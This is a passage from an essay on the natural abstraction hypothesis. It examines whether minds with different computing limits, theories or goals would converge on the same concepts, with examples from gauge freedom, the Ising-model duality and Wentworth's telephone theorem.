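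Defenders can reasonably answer that Bob's variable has to be useful to Bob. Suppose he can quickly use it to produce a realistic example of one of the observables, such as a DNA sample from a typical tree. By the redundancy condition, Alice can then read her own latent off the example, provided that doing so is easy. Only one value of her latent is compatible with Bob's variable, so any example he produces will give her the right one. Alice can therefore carry out the translation in practice.

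The answer fails if Bob can only check examples. A website that stores passwords in scrambled form can check the password you enter but can't recover one you have forgotten. Similarly, Bob's scrambled genome could let him recognize a member of the species, though neither he nor Alice could say what the genome was. This is a problem only for latents with very many possible values. If Alice's latent were a temperature in whole degrees, she could show Bob an example at each temperature and see which one he accepted.

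### Cheap and correct reasoning

Harwood's pixel game in *Abstractions are not Natural* can be played perfectly by a long program or a short one. The long one is a lookup table with two instructions for each square, one for when it is black and one for when it is white, or 72 in all. The short one has four instructions, two for the top half of the board and two for the bottom half, plus a definition of the halves. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the table would need two million instructions, while the short program would still need four.

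Harwood asked Wentworth whether it was practically impossible to model the world without natural abstractions. Wentworth said it was possible but could take exponentially more computing or data. A commenter took this to mean that some abstractions need fewer resources than others and that agents converge on those. The commenter added that many kinds of resource savings hold across agents, senses and environments, but could in theory differ.

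Wentworth preferred to say that a mind can reason about all the low-level detail, which is correct but takes a lot of computation. It can also use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, but then its predictions are wrong. He said that reasoning correctly with little computation means using natural abstractions, though two minds may use different ones and may be wrong about different things.

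This is a good reply to the lookup table because it explains why a mind with room for 72 instructions can do without the concept of a half, and why few minds could do so on a much larger board. But it makes natural abstractions useful only to minds with limited computing power, since a mind with unlimited power could reason about every detail. Every actual mind has limits, so this is a small concession in practice. However, their limits differ, so the hypothesis depends on whether the same things are easy for different minds to compute.

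Patterns can also be correct to different degrees. Jones's simple pattern takes little computation and is correct three times out of four, while Brown's takes more and is correct nineteen times out of twenty. Almost every summary of a real object is only approximately correct, because it leaves out details that make some small difference. A mind has to decide how much extra computation greater accuracy is worth, and Wentworth's reply doesn't settle that.

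### When minds with different limits find the same things cheap

The case that minds with different computing power would agree on abstractions is strongest when the resources needed for an exact description grow exponentially with the size of the system. A computer needs 2ⁿ numbers to store the exact quantum state of n particles that can each be in two basic states. A mind with a thousand times more memory could handle only about ten more particles, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even a mind with a million times our resources couldn't simulate a cup of tea this way, so it would have as much reason as we do to use temperature.

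An agent's goals matter much more when the detailed method takes only somewhat more computation. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes because Einstein's takes more work and the difference is usually tiny. Clocks on GPS satellites are an exception, since ignoring relativity would produce position errors of several kilometres within a day. Harwood similarly argues that even if general relativity is the objectively correct way to think about gravity, an agent might not adopt it because its brain struggles with the mathematics, or because Newton's theory is enough for everything it wants to do.

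Minds can also be short of different resources. Chess programs can consult tables that give the outcome, assuming best play, of every position with seven or fewer pieces. A player with enormous memory and very little time would do well to use these tables, and would not need concepts such as the passed pawn. A human player can memorize little of the tables and has to use those concepts. Neither player is simply more capable than the other, so we can't conclude that every mind with enough ability would arrive at the human's concepts.

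The type of machine also matters. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which would break RSA. A mind running on such a computer could easily recover the yes or no hidden in the ciphertext, which would be out of reach for a mind running on an ordinary one. It is hard to say how much of nature is like this. Most everyday regularities don't depend on factoring large numbers, and natural processes aren't designed to hide their structure as ciphers are.

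What a mind has already learned probably matters more. Dennett mentions that expert chess players can glance at a board from a real game and reproduce it accurately, but do much worse when the pieces are in random places. Novices find both boards equally hard to remember. The experts' knowledge lets them store some arrangements using little memory. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) similarly describes conceptual development as reorganizing the possible concepts so that the most useful ones are easy to reach. Eventually a few bits from the environment are enough to call up a concept that contains far more information. Two minds with identical hardware could therefore find different concepts easy to reach because they learned different things first.

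A mind may also be able to use a concept that it could never have discovered. The code-breaker could use the secret key once somebody gave it to her, but she could never have found it herself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the concepts that neural networks do learn from those they can learn, and counts natural latents among the arguments that networks end up learning the same concepts. If they do, mismatches between human and machine concepts should become less of a problem as networks grow. But a learner that settles for the first feature that works, as neural networks often do, may never reach a concept that would have required less computation in the long run.

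Minds that communicate have an additional reason to agree on concepts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers learners with finite and partial experience, and argues that good concepts are easy to align across minds as well as useful to one. Many cultures have arrived at something like "water" without a shared education. The paper also argues that the boundaries of concepts are not fixed, because people redraw them when a competing explanation predicts more. If two minds have to cooperate, a concept that only one of them can use easily is hard to talk about, so both do better with one that is easy for both. A mind that has worked out its theory alone has no such reason to change, and may find its own variables the easiest to use mainly because it has used them the longest.

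## Different theories that describe the same facts equally well

Philosophers of science have long doubted that the evidence allows only one theory. If it did, a mind working alone would arrive at the same theory as everyone else. They speak of underdetermination when the evidence isn't enough to settle what to believe. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can rule out six oranges, but you can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

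A receipt would settle that case, and more evidence settles many scientific ones. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that evidence may later distinguish two theories nobody can tell apart today, because new instruments change what people can observe and scientists revise the background assumptions they need for any prediction. If more evidence would help, the objection is just a version of the one about senses. A harder objection concerns theories that no possible observation could distinguish but that have different ontologies, meaning different sets of things and variables. Physics has several such pairs, and some are much bigger problems for the natural abstraction hypothesis than others.

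### Quantities that nobody can observe

A bird can sit safely on a wire at 10,000 volts because both its feet are at nearly the same voltage. If every point in the universe were 100 volts higher, every current and every spark would stay the same. Physicists call the freedom to make such changes gauge freedom. In the full theory, an electric potential φ and a magnetic potential A determine the electric and magnetic fields:

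E = −∇φ − ∂A/∂t and B = ∇ × A.

For any smooth function χ of place and time, replacing φ with φ − ∂χ/∂t and A with A + ∇χ leaves E and B unchanged. The two extra terms in E cancel, and the extra term in B is always zero. Adding 100 volts everywhere is the case χ = −100t.

Suppose a uniform magnetic field points straight up. Alice describes it with a vector potential that points north and grows with distance to the east. Bob uses one that points west and grows with distance to the north. Although their potentials point in different directions almost everywhere, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about every compass needle and electric motor.

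In Newton's mechanics, two balls that approach each other at 3 metres per second collide in the same way whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant 1,000 metres per second. Newton believed it was at rest but realised that his laws gave no way to detect such motion. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this to construct infinitely many rival theories, one for each possible velocity of the universe, that all make the same predictions.

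The standard reply is to keep only what every version shares. Alice and Bob can drop their potentials and keep the fields, and Newtonians can drop absolute velocity and keep relative velocities and accelerations. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, has argued that this reply works quite generally. According to Weatherall (2018), *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, Norton holds that if no evidence could separate two theories, they must be so closely related that either they are the same theory or one is clearly preferable, for example because the other contains unnecessary structure.

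This reply follows from Wentworth's definitions. A natural latent has to be recoverable from each of several parts of a system, and no part of the universe gives any evidence of the universe's absolute velocity, so absolute velocity is not a natural latent. If all the examples were like these, the objection would fail.

But it can be hard to decide which structure is unnecessary. In the usual version of Newton's theory of gravity, a force makes bodies accelerate. In another version, there is no gravitational force. Mass curves spacetime, and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. An extra pull that acted equally on everything in the universe would be undetectable, because everything would fall together. Each description in terms of curvature therefore corresponds to many descriptions in terms of force. The philosopher Clark Glymour required the descriptions in equivalent theories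 to match one to one, and concluded that these two are different theories.

Weatherall points out that the same test would separate electromagnetism with potentials from electromagnetism with fields, which physicists use interchangeably. His own criterion, which allows different potentials to represent the same situation, makes the two versions of electromagnetism equivalent. For gravity, the answer depends on whether one already regards the undetectably different versions with forces as the same. John Earman counts the two theories of gravity as serious rivals, while Norton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, thinks they are two notations for one theory. Two minds that held these theories would agree about every orbit, but only one would have the concept of a gravitational force.

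### Forces and least action

In 1788, a century after Newton's *Principia*, Joseph-Louis Lagrange published a way of doing mechanics that doesn't start from forces. Suppose you throw a ball straight up and catch it two seconds later, with no air resistance and an acceleration due to gravity of 10 metres per second per second. With Newton's method, the ball rises for one second and falls for one second, so it reaches a height of 5 metres.

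With Lagrange's method, you compare whole paths. At each moment, subtract the ball's potential energy from its kinetic energy, and add up the result over the flight. Physicists call the total the action. Consider paths in which the height at time t is a·t(2 − t), so that the ball rises to a metres. The action for each kilogram is

(4/3)(a² − 10a),

which is smallest when a = 5. In simple cases like this one, the actual path is the one with the least action. The two methods give the same answer, but one works forward from moment to moment and the other needs both ends of the flight.

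They also make different problems easy. For a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end, Newton's approach requires tracking two coordinates for each weight and solving for two unknown tensions, whereas Lagrange's method needs only two angles. Friction is easier to handle with Newton's approach, which just adds another force, because the basic form of the least-action method can't represent it. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton reformulated mechanics again, in terms of positions, momenta and total energy. His version became the usual starting point for quantum mechanics in the 1920s, so two minds with equivalent theories may not find it equally easy to reach the next theory.

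The earlier reply doesn't work as well here because force, unlike absolute velocity, can be measured, for example as the tension in a string. Keeping only what the two methods have in common would preserve the paths of the weights but lose "force" and "action", the concepts that physicists reason with. Defenders can more convincingly reply that a capable mind would learn both methods, as physics students do. This works for mechanics, because converting between the methods takes about a page of algebra. But a mind with room for only one method might reasonably choose either.

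Sometimes two theories that fit the same facts can't both be right about what exists. In the usual form of quantum mechanics, a particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm proposed in 1952, every particle always has an exact position and the world is deterministic. Most experts think the two theories make the same predictions. The argument for this treats every measurement as a measurement of position, such as the position of a pointer on a dial, and Weatherall notes that it depends on assumptions about which measuring devices are possible. Philosophers rarely regard the theories as equivalent. But the theories differ about particles, and followers of either one could have the same concepts of pointers, dials and trees.

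### A hot magnet that matches a cold one

In physics, a duality is an exact correspondence between theories that may look entirely different. De Haro and Cinti (2025), in *Dualities in Physics*, define it as a one-to-one matching of the states and quantities of two models. Matching quantities must have the same values, and matching states must still match as they change over time.

A row of small magnets, each pointing up or down, shows how such a matching can change a description. Alice records the direction of every magnet as +1 or −1. Bob records the direction of the first magnet and then, for each neighbouring pair, +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Each record determines the other exactly. To check for a wall, a place where neighbours differ, Alice compares two magnets, while Bob reads one number. The direction of the 500th magnet is a single entry in Alice's record, but Bob has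 to multiply the first magnet's direction by the 499 agreement numbers that follow it.

The most famous example of duality in the study of magnets is the two-dimensional Ising model, in which the magnets sit on a square grid and neighbours have less energy when they agree. The number K is the strength of this preference, J, divided by the temperature (in units of energy). When K is large, the grid is cold and most magnets point the same way. When K is small, heat scrambles them and the grid has no overall direction. In 1941 Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found that a grid with one value of K corresponds to a grid with another value, K*, where

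sinh 2K · sinh 2K* = 1.

For K = 0.3, sinh 0.6 is about 0.637 and its reciprocal is about 1.571, which is sinh 1.233. So K* is about 0.617.

| | Hot grid | Cold grid |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.3 | 0.617 |
| Temperature (in units of J) | 3.33 | 1.62 |
| Average direction of the magnets | 0 | 0.98 |
| Factor for each unit of a loop's length | tanh K = 0.291 | e^(−2K) = 0.291 |

The last row explains why the two grids match. In the cold grid, you can describe an arrangement by its walls, which form closed loops around the patches of magnets that point the other way. Each unit of wall multiplies the arrangement's probability by e^(−2K), which is 0.291 here. A single reversed magnet has a wall of length four around it, so an arrangement with one reversed magnet is 0.291⁴, or about 0.007, times as likely as one with no walls.

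For the hot grid, the important quantity is the partition function Z, a sum over all arrangements from which physicists calculate the average energy and other bulk properties. You can rewrite Z as a sum over closed loops too. These loops aren't walls. They are chains of neighbouring magnets along which influence passes, and each unit of length contributes a factor of tanh K. The Kramers–Wannier relation makes the two factors equal, so the sums over loops are the same. For a large grid of N magnets, the result is

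Z(K) / (sinh 2K)^(N/2) = Z(K*) / (sinh 2K*)^(N/2).

Kramers and Wannier used the relation to locate the temperature at which a grid loses its overall direction. If this happens at only one temperature, K and K* must be equal there, which gives K ≈ 0.441. They found this value before anyone had solved the model exactly.

The correspondence is between averages over all arrangements, so no single arrangement of the hot grid matches one of the cold grid. It also spreads things out, as Bob's record did. Take two magnets in the cold grid that are ten squares apart, and ask how often they agree. The average of the product of their directions equals an average in the hot grid:

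average of e^(−2K(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀)), with K = 0.3,

where each p is the product of the directions of two neighbouring magnets on opposite sides of the line between the two places. A question about two magnets becomes a question about twenty, and the number grows with the distance between the two places. Physicists call the hot grid's counterpart of the cold grid's average direction a disorder parameter, because it is zero when the hot grid's own magnets line up and differs from zero when they don't.

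### Which parts a system has

This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because Wentworth's definitions start from a system that somebody has already divided into parts. Asking what a summary preserves at a distance also requires knowing which parts are far apart. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time. Their theorem doesn't require this, but it does assume that the two agents can agree on "*some* way to break up" what they observe.

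Suppose each neighbouring pair in the row of magnets differs with probability 1%, independently of the others, as in a very cold row. Alice treats the magnets as the parts. The 1st and 11th magnets agree about 91% of the time and share about 0.56 bits of mutual information. Nearby short stretches of the row nearly always point the same way, so "this region points up" is roughly the sort of concept that Wentworth's definitions pick out.

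Bob's parts are the first magnet and the places where a wall might be. They are all independent, so they contain no redundant information about one another, and the best summary of how they are related is empty. Yet he and Alice agree on the probability of every arrangement and can convert each other's records exactly.

The two particles on a line that Chan, Lang and Jenner discuss lose their redundancy in the same way, and the magnets show that this can happen to any number of parts at once. The theorem about translation is still true, but it doesn't apply in such cases because the two agents have divided the system differently.

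Defenders can answer that the physical world favours some divisions over others. A compass near the 500th magnet responds to that magnet, which in Bob's terms is a product of 500 numbers. Instruments and sense organs mostly respond to what is near them, so any mind with a body has a reason to prefer variables that belong to particular places. This seems right for ordinary matter, and it makes the preferred division a fact about the world, as defenders want. But it is an extra premise about how minds interact with things, and the definitions don't include it.

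Some dualities in string theory also put distance in doubt. One matches a theory of a space that curls round on itself with radius R to a theory of such a space with radius 1/R. Another matches a theory with gravity in n dimensions to a theory without gravity in n − 1. If two minds held theories with different numbers of dimensions, parts far apart in one theory might have no counterparts far apart in the other.

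There are reasons not to rely heavily on these examples. Weatherall notes that the second example is not a mathematical theorem and that it isn't entirely clear how to state it precisely. The theory with gravity also describes a universe with a different overall shape from ours. Still, De Haro and Cinti mention correspondences of this kind between gravitational systems and solid materials made in the laboratory.

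Minds with such different theories might still agree on how to divide some of what they observe. For example, two physicists on opposite sides of a duality can both read the same dial at noon and at one o'clock. The theorem applies to those two readings if the physicists' theories fully explain how the readings are related. The physicists can then translate any natural latents of the readings between their theories, which may be enough for them to talk to each other, though it doesn't make their internal concepts alike.

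There may also be no exact rivals outside physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science notice that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical theories, and they want to see a rival before they worry about it. Earman suspects that only a lack of imagination prevents us from finding more. The burden of proof seems to be his, since nobody has yet produced, for example, a description of a forest that contains no trees and is as good as ours in every respect.

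### One theory or two

The two sides of a duality can have different ontologies only if they are different theories. Some philosophers in the early and mid-20th century thought that theories with the same predictions were the same theory. In the 1970s, Glymour and Quine also required a way to translate each theory into the other that preserves truth. The logical version of this test adds definitions of each theory's terms to the other. The theories are equivalent if the two enlarged theories have the same consequences.

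Lawrence Sklar objected that a formal translation leaves out what the theories are about. The same mathematics can describe a grain of pollen drifting in water and a price moving on the stock market. Replacing "position" with "price" turns one theory into the other, but they are still different theories. Kevin Coffey went further and argued that formal tests can't settle whether two theories are equivalent, because that depends on whether people interpret them as describing the same things.

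The same disagreement appears in the work on dualities. Dean Rickles holds that dual theories are different descriptions of one underlying structure, and he conjectures that there is always a third theory that captures it. Jeremy Butterfield replies that dual theories can describe the world in incompatible ways. If one theory gives space a radius of R and the other 1/R, they give space different sizes, even though an exact rule converts one theory into the other.

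De Haro and Cinti think that whether duals describe the same things depends on how they are interpreted. An internal interpretation gives physical meaning only to what the duals share, called the common core. An external interpretation also gives meaning to what is specific to each, so the duals describe different things. They take an analogy from De Haro and Butterfield's *The Philosophy and Physics of Duality* (2025), which compares the common core to a mathematical group. Turning a coin over and multiplying a number by −1 are different operations, but doing either one twice changes nothing. The group is that shared pattern, and both operations represent it.

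Quantum mechanics supports the view that dual theories are one theory. In the 1920s Werner Heisenberg calculated with arrays of numbers and Erwin Schrödinger with waves, and physicists argued about which of them was right. John von Neumann's 1932 book presented both as ways of writing the same states in a more abstract space, much as a street address and a latitude and longitude can give the same location. Hardly anyone now thinks the two men had rival pictures of the world.

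The Ising model is a good case for the opposite view. Both duals are Ising models, so that is their common core, but one is hot and the other is cold. De Haro and Cinti point out that an interpretation that fits both can't assign the magnet a definite temperature. That is awkward for the view that we should keep only what all versions share, because temperature is a standard example of a natural abstraction. We can measure an actual magnet's temperature with a thermometer. The hot and cold grids are different systems that happen to have matching mathematics.

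*Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) describes one way to find a common core, by removing whatever structure two models don't share, and discusses how much to remove. In one case, physicists take two models that start from different classical equations, drop those equations, and get two matching quantum models. Removing enough structure would leave almost any two theories with something in common. So a defender who says that two minds share a common core also has to show that the core contains the concepts those minds use.

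### What an exact translation costs

Defenders have a strong reply that works however many theories there are. If each description can be worked out exactly from the other, both have the same mutual information with everything else, so anything one mind can predict, the other can too. On this view, the difference between Alice's variables and Bob's matters no more than the difference between measuring in feet and measuring in metres.

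This would be decisive for minds with exact data and unlimited time, but with small errors it can fail badly. Suppose Bob misjudges one neighbouring pair in a thousand and wants to know the direction of the 1,001st magnet. He has to multiply a thousand of his agreement numbers, and an odd number of mistakes gives him the wrong answer. His chance of being right is

(1 + 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰)/2 ≈ 0.57,

which is only slightly better than a coin toss. If Alice misreads one magnet in a thousand, she is still right about any particular wall 99.8% of the time. So the exact translation works well in one direction with imperfect data and is nearly useless in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates small errors, but it covers only natural latents, and the direction of the 1,001st magnet isn't one for Bob's parts.

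Other translations take little computation in either direction. A sound engineer can store a recording as the air pressure at each moment or as the amount of each frequency. A click is brief but contains all frequencies, while a steady tone has one frequency but lasts a long time. Physicists use the same mathematics to convert between describing a quantum particle by position and by momentum. Converting a million sound samples takes about a trillion multiplications by the obvious method, but only tens of millions of steps by the standard fast method, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. So for sound, the defender's reply works even for quite limited minds.

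A translation may also be hard to find even if it is easy to use. Lagrange published his method a hundred years after Newton, and Kramers and Wannier found their relation about two decades after physicists first wrote down the Ising model. Minds that have never met would have to find the translation themselves, so they may be no better placed than the code-breaker was without the secret key.

But learning a second description is often worth the effort. De Haro and Cinti call a common feature of dualities "hard-easy", because a calculation that is hard in one description can be easy in the other. In one duality between electric and magnetic charge, the two charges are inversely related, so when one is small and its effects are easy to calculate, the other is large. A physicist who is stuck in one description can translate the problem into the other, solve it there and translate the answer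 back. This gives capable minds a reason to learn each other's variables even if they started with different ones. That reason applies only to problems they need to solve, however, so a mind whose questions are all easy in its own variables has no use for the other set.

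## The reply that distant goals depend only on widely copied information

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis answer each of the objections so far separately, but Wentworth also has a general reply, meant to apply whatever a mind's goals are. He argues that most goals concern things distant in space or time, and that very little information about any one part of the world gets that far. If all distant goals depend on the same few facts about a system, minds with very different goals have a reason to track those facts.

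### The argument step by step

In our universe, a thing directly affects only what is next to it, so its influence on anything distant has to pass through everything in between. Each step adds noise, meaning the effects of things that nobody is tracking. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon washes out the small effects of the cat's moving hairs, so they never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. The cat's position and direction have more stable effects, so the mouse needs to know them. Chan, Lang and Jenner think the same would be true for many goals other than escaping.

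Chaos makes the loss much faster. Suppose each collision between billiard balls multiplies the error in a ball's direction by ten. A player who knows the direction to within a millionth of a degree could be wrong by 100 degrees after eight collisions. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only three collisions. Observers with very different instruments therefore lose track of the balls after a similar number of collisions.

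An error that grows in proportion to the quantity itself does not reduce a prediction's relative accuracy. If a biologist counts 1,000 bacteria to within 1% and they double every hour, she can predict that there will be 1,024,000 ten hours later, still to within 1%.

The last step brings in goals. Let f(near) again be a summary that keeps everything the detailed state of a system reveals about something distant, and let u(far) be how good each distant outcome is according to some goal. The expected value of a near state is then

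E[u(far) | near] = Σ u(far) · P[far | near] = Σ u(far) · P[far | f(near)].

The summary f doesn't depend on u. If two near states have the same summary, they are equally good for every goal about the distant thing. Agents that want opposite outcomes for the distant thing can therefore ignore the same details. As Wentworth told Filan, the information that gets through is "the only channel you have to interact with things far away".

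### A noisy relay

Suppose someone whispers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and each listener passes the word on but gets it wrong 10% of the time. After one relay, the correlation between the message and the original is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each further relay multiplies it by 0.8.

| Number of relays | Correlation with the original | Chance that the message is right | Mutual information with the original, in bits |
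|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |
| 20, without errors | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Suppose an onlooker wins $100 if the twentieth relay delivers a yes. Changing the original message from no to yes raises her chance of winning by 0.8²⁰, or about 1.15 percentage points, so the change is worth $1.15 to her. With a million-dollar prize it is worth about $11,500, and she has good reason to care about the original message. So a goal with high enough stakes can depend on information that has almost disappeared. The defender can reply that the stakes would have to grow exponentially with the number of relays to keep the change equally valuable. After 100 relays, it is worth about a fiftieth of a cent to her, even with a million dollars at stake.

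### The telephone theorem

Wentworth proved a general version of this in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's whispering game, in which players usually garble the words but the length of the message tends to get through. The theorem is about an infinite chain of layers M₀, M₁, M₂, …, in which each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. In a physical system, a layer is a Markov blanket, a boundary that all influence between the inside and the outside has to cross. For example, when someone estimates a toaster's temperature from the air across the kitchen, the layers are shells of air around the toaster. Layers can also be successive moments in time.

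Let fₙ(Mₙ) = P[M₀ | Mₙ], the probabilities that someone who sees only layer n should give to the possible originals. These probabilities contain everything that layer n reveals about the original. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. No layer can contain more information about the original than the layer before it, so I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises as n grows.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches some limit, and the loss at each layer shrinks towards nothing.
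3. The loss at a layer equals the average gap, in bits, between the probabilities based on that layer and those based on the next.
4. Far along the chain, the two sets of probabilities are therefore nearly the same: fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this last relation a deterministic constraint, because a quantity in one layer determines a quantity in the next. His standard example is the conserved energy of a gas. In the long run, information about the original either travels through such constraints or disappears.

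In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, Leon Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological". In his summary, you can predict the original as well as possible if you keep the probabilities that the last layer gives you, and you can't keep losing information forever. He thought Wentworth really wanted to replace those probabilities with simple quantities such as an average or a temperature, and he had no idea how to find such quantities in general. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but the argument about goals requires only that all distant effects pass through some summary, whatever its form.

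Lang's other doubt is more relevant to that argument. The theorem concerns what increasingly distant layers reveal about one fixed original, but an agent has the opposite problem of finding which facts about a nearby thing matter for many different distant ones. This doubt seems answerable, because layer n + 1 depends on the original only through layer n. If a summary of the original predicts layer n as well as the full original does, it also does so for every later layer.

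A bigger gap is that the theorem doesn't guarantee a small summary. It holds even for a chain that loses no information, where the summary can be as large as the original. Wentworth once wrote that it was "basically proven" that distant summaries are much smaller than the systems they describe. After Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, he conceded that he had claimed too much.

The size of the summary depends on the system. A numerical example in the slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* suggests it can be small. The singular values of a covariance matrix measure the strength of the separate channels linking two sets of variables. In the example, successive values are about 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so one combination of variables carries nearly the whole relationship. But solid objects can keep a great deal of detail. A one-terabyte hard disk holds 8 trillion bits for years,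 and a pebble can keep its scratches for centuries.

Harwood's pixel board in *Abstractions are not Natural* has no noise, so all 36 colours persist until a player flips one. The argument from distance therefore gives no reason to prefer concepts based on halves to concepts based on rims. It is a strong argument against concepts for details that noise destroys, such as the jiggling of one atom, but it gives little help in choosing among details that last.

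### Why surviving information is found in many places

Any information about the original that reaches the twentieth layer has passed through the nineteen before it, so you can recover it from any of them. Information that reaches distant layers is therefore redundant.

Copying also lets information survive when no single copy preserves it well. *The Telephone Theorem* gives an example in which somebody cuts two pieces of string to match a first one, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Suppose each cut has a random error of about 1 millimetre. After ten generations there are 1,024 strings, and each is typically off from the original length by √10, or about 3.2 millimetres. But their average is typically off by slightly less than 1 millimetre, and its typical error stays below 1 millimetre however many generations follow. If the person had cut only one new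 string each time, the error would have grown without limit.

One reader doubted that every layer has to contain the information, since a person can forget an insight and have it again years later, or ask a friend to repeat a sentence a week after mishearing it. But a layer has to include everything that carries influence past it, such as the friend's memory. Another reader pointed out that a hundred-year-old photograph of a star ten light-years away brings information across a huge distance in two hops. Wentworth replied that the light crossed many layers of space and the photograph survived many moments. It feels like two hops only because each layer preserved the information almost perfectly.

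The argument shows that surviving information is present in every layer, but not that you can read it from any small patch, because a whole layer can contain information that no small part of it does. For example, if two couriers each carry half of a torn map along different roads, together they have the whole map at every moment, but nobody on either road can read all of it.

### Whether the reply is circular

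The critic who raised the example of the single gas molecule made two complaints that also apply here. The first is that influence matters only to someone who already cares about the thing influenced. The second is that any rival grouping of states influences just as many other groupings.

Defenders have a good answer to the charge of circularity. The summary f(near) keeps all the information the system provides about the whole distant state. Any grouping of distant states depends only on that whole state, so the summary is enough for every grouping at once. Nobody has to choose which groupings matter or count them.

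The critic's point about counting fails if the information has been lost. Suppose the people in the relay also pass on a colour, red or blue, and never get it wrong. Many groupings of the final messages depend on the original colour. But however you group them, changing the original yes to a no alters the chance that the final message falls in a given group by at most 1.15 percentage points. You can't construct an equally good set of groupings for the yes or no, because the final messages contain almost no information about it.

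But he is right about an observer who tracks everything. If somebody wrote down which whispers went wrong, you could recover the original from the final message by checking whether the number of mistakes was odd or even. Under the usual laws of physics, an isolated system never loses information, because its motion could in principle be run backwards. So every grouping of near states corresponds exactly to some grouping of distant ones, although the distant grouping would usually be too scrambled for any mind to use.

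The argument depends on what observers fail to track, but only mildly, since every actual observer fails to track nearly everything. The circularity objection mostly fails for someone who already has a goal about something distant, but the argument doesn't explain why a mind's goals should be about distant things.

### Goals about near and brief things

Wentworth answered that question by telling Filan that the agents worth studying are those that optimise things far away. If something optimises only a one-centimetre cube around itself, he said, we mostly don't care about it except insofar as it affects things further off. That may well be true, but it narrows the hypothesis to agents with distant goals, and his reason for narrowing it is that we care more about those agents.

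The restriction to distant goals excludes fewer goals than one might expect, because a goal about a very small object can still be distant in time. In the 1980s the physicist Hans Dehmelt's group kept a single positron, a particle of antimatter, in a trap for about three months. The physicists could pursue this goal only because the trap kept the particle in nearly the same place from one day to the next. Similarly, someone who treasures a particular pebble can find it again tomorrow only by features that last until then.

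The argument does not cover goals that are both nearby and short-term. A flea on a cat needs to know about the hair in front of it and has little use for the cat's direction, while a mouse needs the direction and has no use for the hair. A defender can say that the flea's goals reach only a few millimetres, and that the hair's position is the information that survives over that distance. The flea ignores the atoms in the hair, as the theory predicts. But then the two animals summarize the same cat differently because their goals reach different distances.

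### Details that a detector amplifies

Some microscopic details have large effects far away. A PCR test for a virus roughly doubles the copies of a piece of genetic material in each cycle, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. The result may lead someone to cancel a flight to another continent. An engineer could connect a sensitive detector to almost anything, so it seems a goal could depend on any detail.

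Defenders can answer that an agent can't act on a detail nobody can predict. Suppose you win a prize if an atom with a half-life of one minute decays within the next minute, and a Geiger counter will click if it does. Your chance is 50%, and according to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement of the atom beforehand could improve your estimate. The prize depends entirely on a microscopic event, but the concepts you can use are the kind of atom, its half-life and the click of the counter.

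The same answer covers chaos, which also amplifies small details. The motions of countless molecules today may each affect whether there is a storm next month, but someone who wants a storm can't predict those effects and so can't use them. The argument from distance concerns only effects that an agent can predict.

This reply fails when the agent can observe or control the detail. Suppose a town has a camera that counts the leaves on one tree and a loud bell that rings whenever the number is odd. Knowing that the number is odd tells you almost nothing else about the tree. But a visitor who wants to stop the bell can pick a leaf, and to understand why that works, she needs the concept of an odd number of leaves. Similarly, a password is an otherwise ordinary string of characters that matters to its owner and to thieves because a computer will open an account for whoever types it.

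Here defenders have to say instead that amplification makes the detail natural. Everyone in town can hear the bell, so whether the number of leaves is odd is now widely copied information. This is consistent with the theory, but it makes a place's natural abstractions depend on which detectors it contains. People build detectors for their own purposes, and eyes and noses evolved because they helped animals survive. As on the shared pixel board, other agents' goals can make an otherwise useless concept worth learning.

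That concession is limited in practice. There are far more microscopic details than detectors, and a newcomer to the town would learn about the bell for the same reasons as everyone else. Goals influence which details get amplified, but any capable mind can notice the result.

### Choosing what is far and what counts as a part

Filan noticed that the telephone theorem contains no measure of distance, because one can pack the layers as tightly or loosely as one likes. Wentworth agreed and said that the layers can be any boundaries that all influence has to cross, even ones that aren't surfaces in space and time.

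The choice of distance can change which information counts as relevant. As Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. By the heat death of the universe, nobody could learn anything about it. A chain that runs far enough would therefore discard the gear's speed, one of Wentworth's favourite examples of a natural abstraction.

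They think that most interesting abstractions apply at finite distances. If each step of a relay goes wrong once in a thousand times, the message's correlation with the original is 0.96 after 20 steps but only 0.14 after 1,000. Whether the message counts as conserved depends on how far it has to go, which usually depends on somebody's purpose.

Defenders can fairly reply that this leaves agents much less freedom than choosing any concepts they like. A summary that is enough for a near layer is also enough for the layers beyond it, so an agent with more distant goals can compute what it needs from the summary of an agent with closer goals. Two agents whose goals lie in the same direction may want different amounts of detail, but their concepts will be related.

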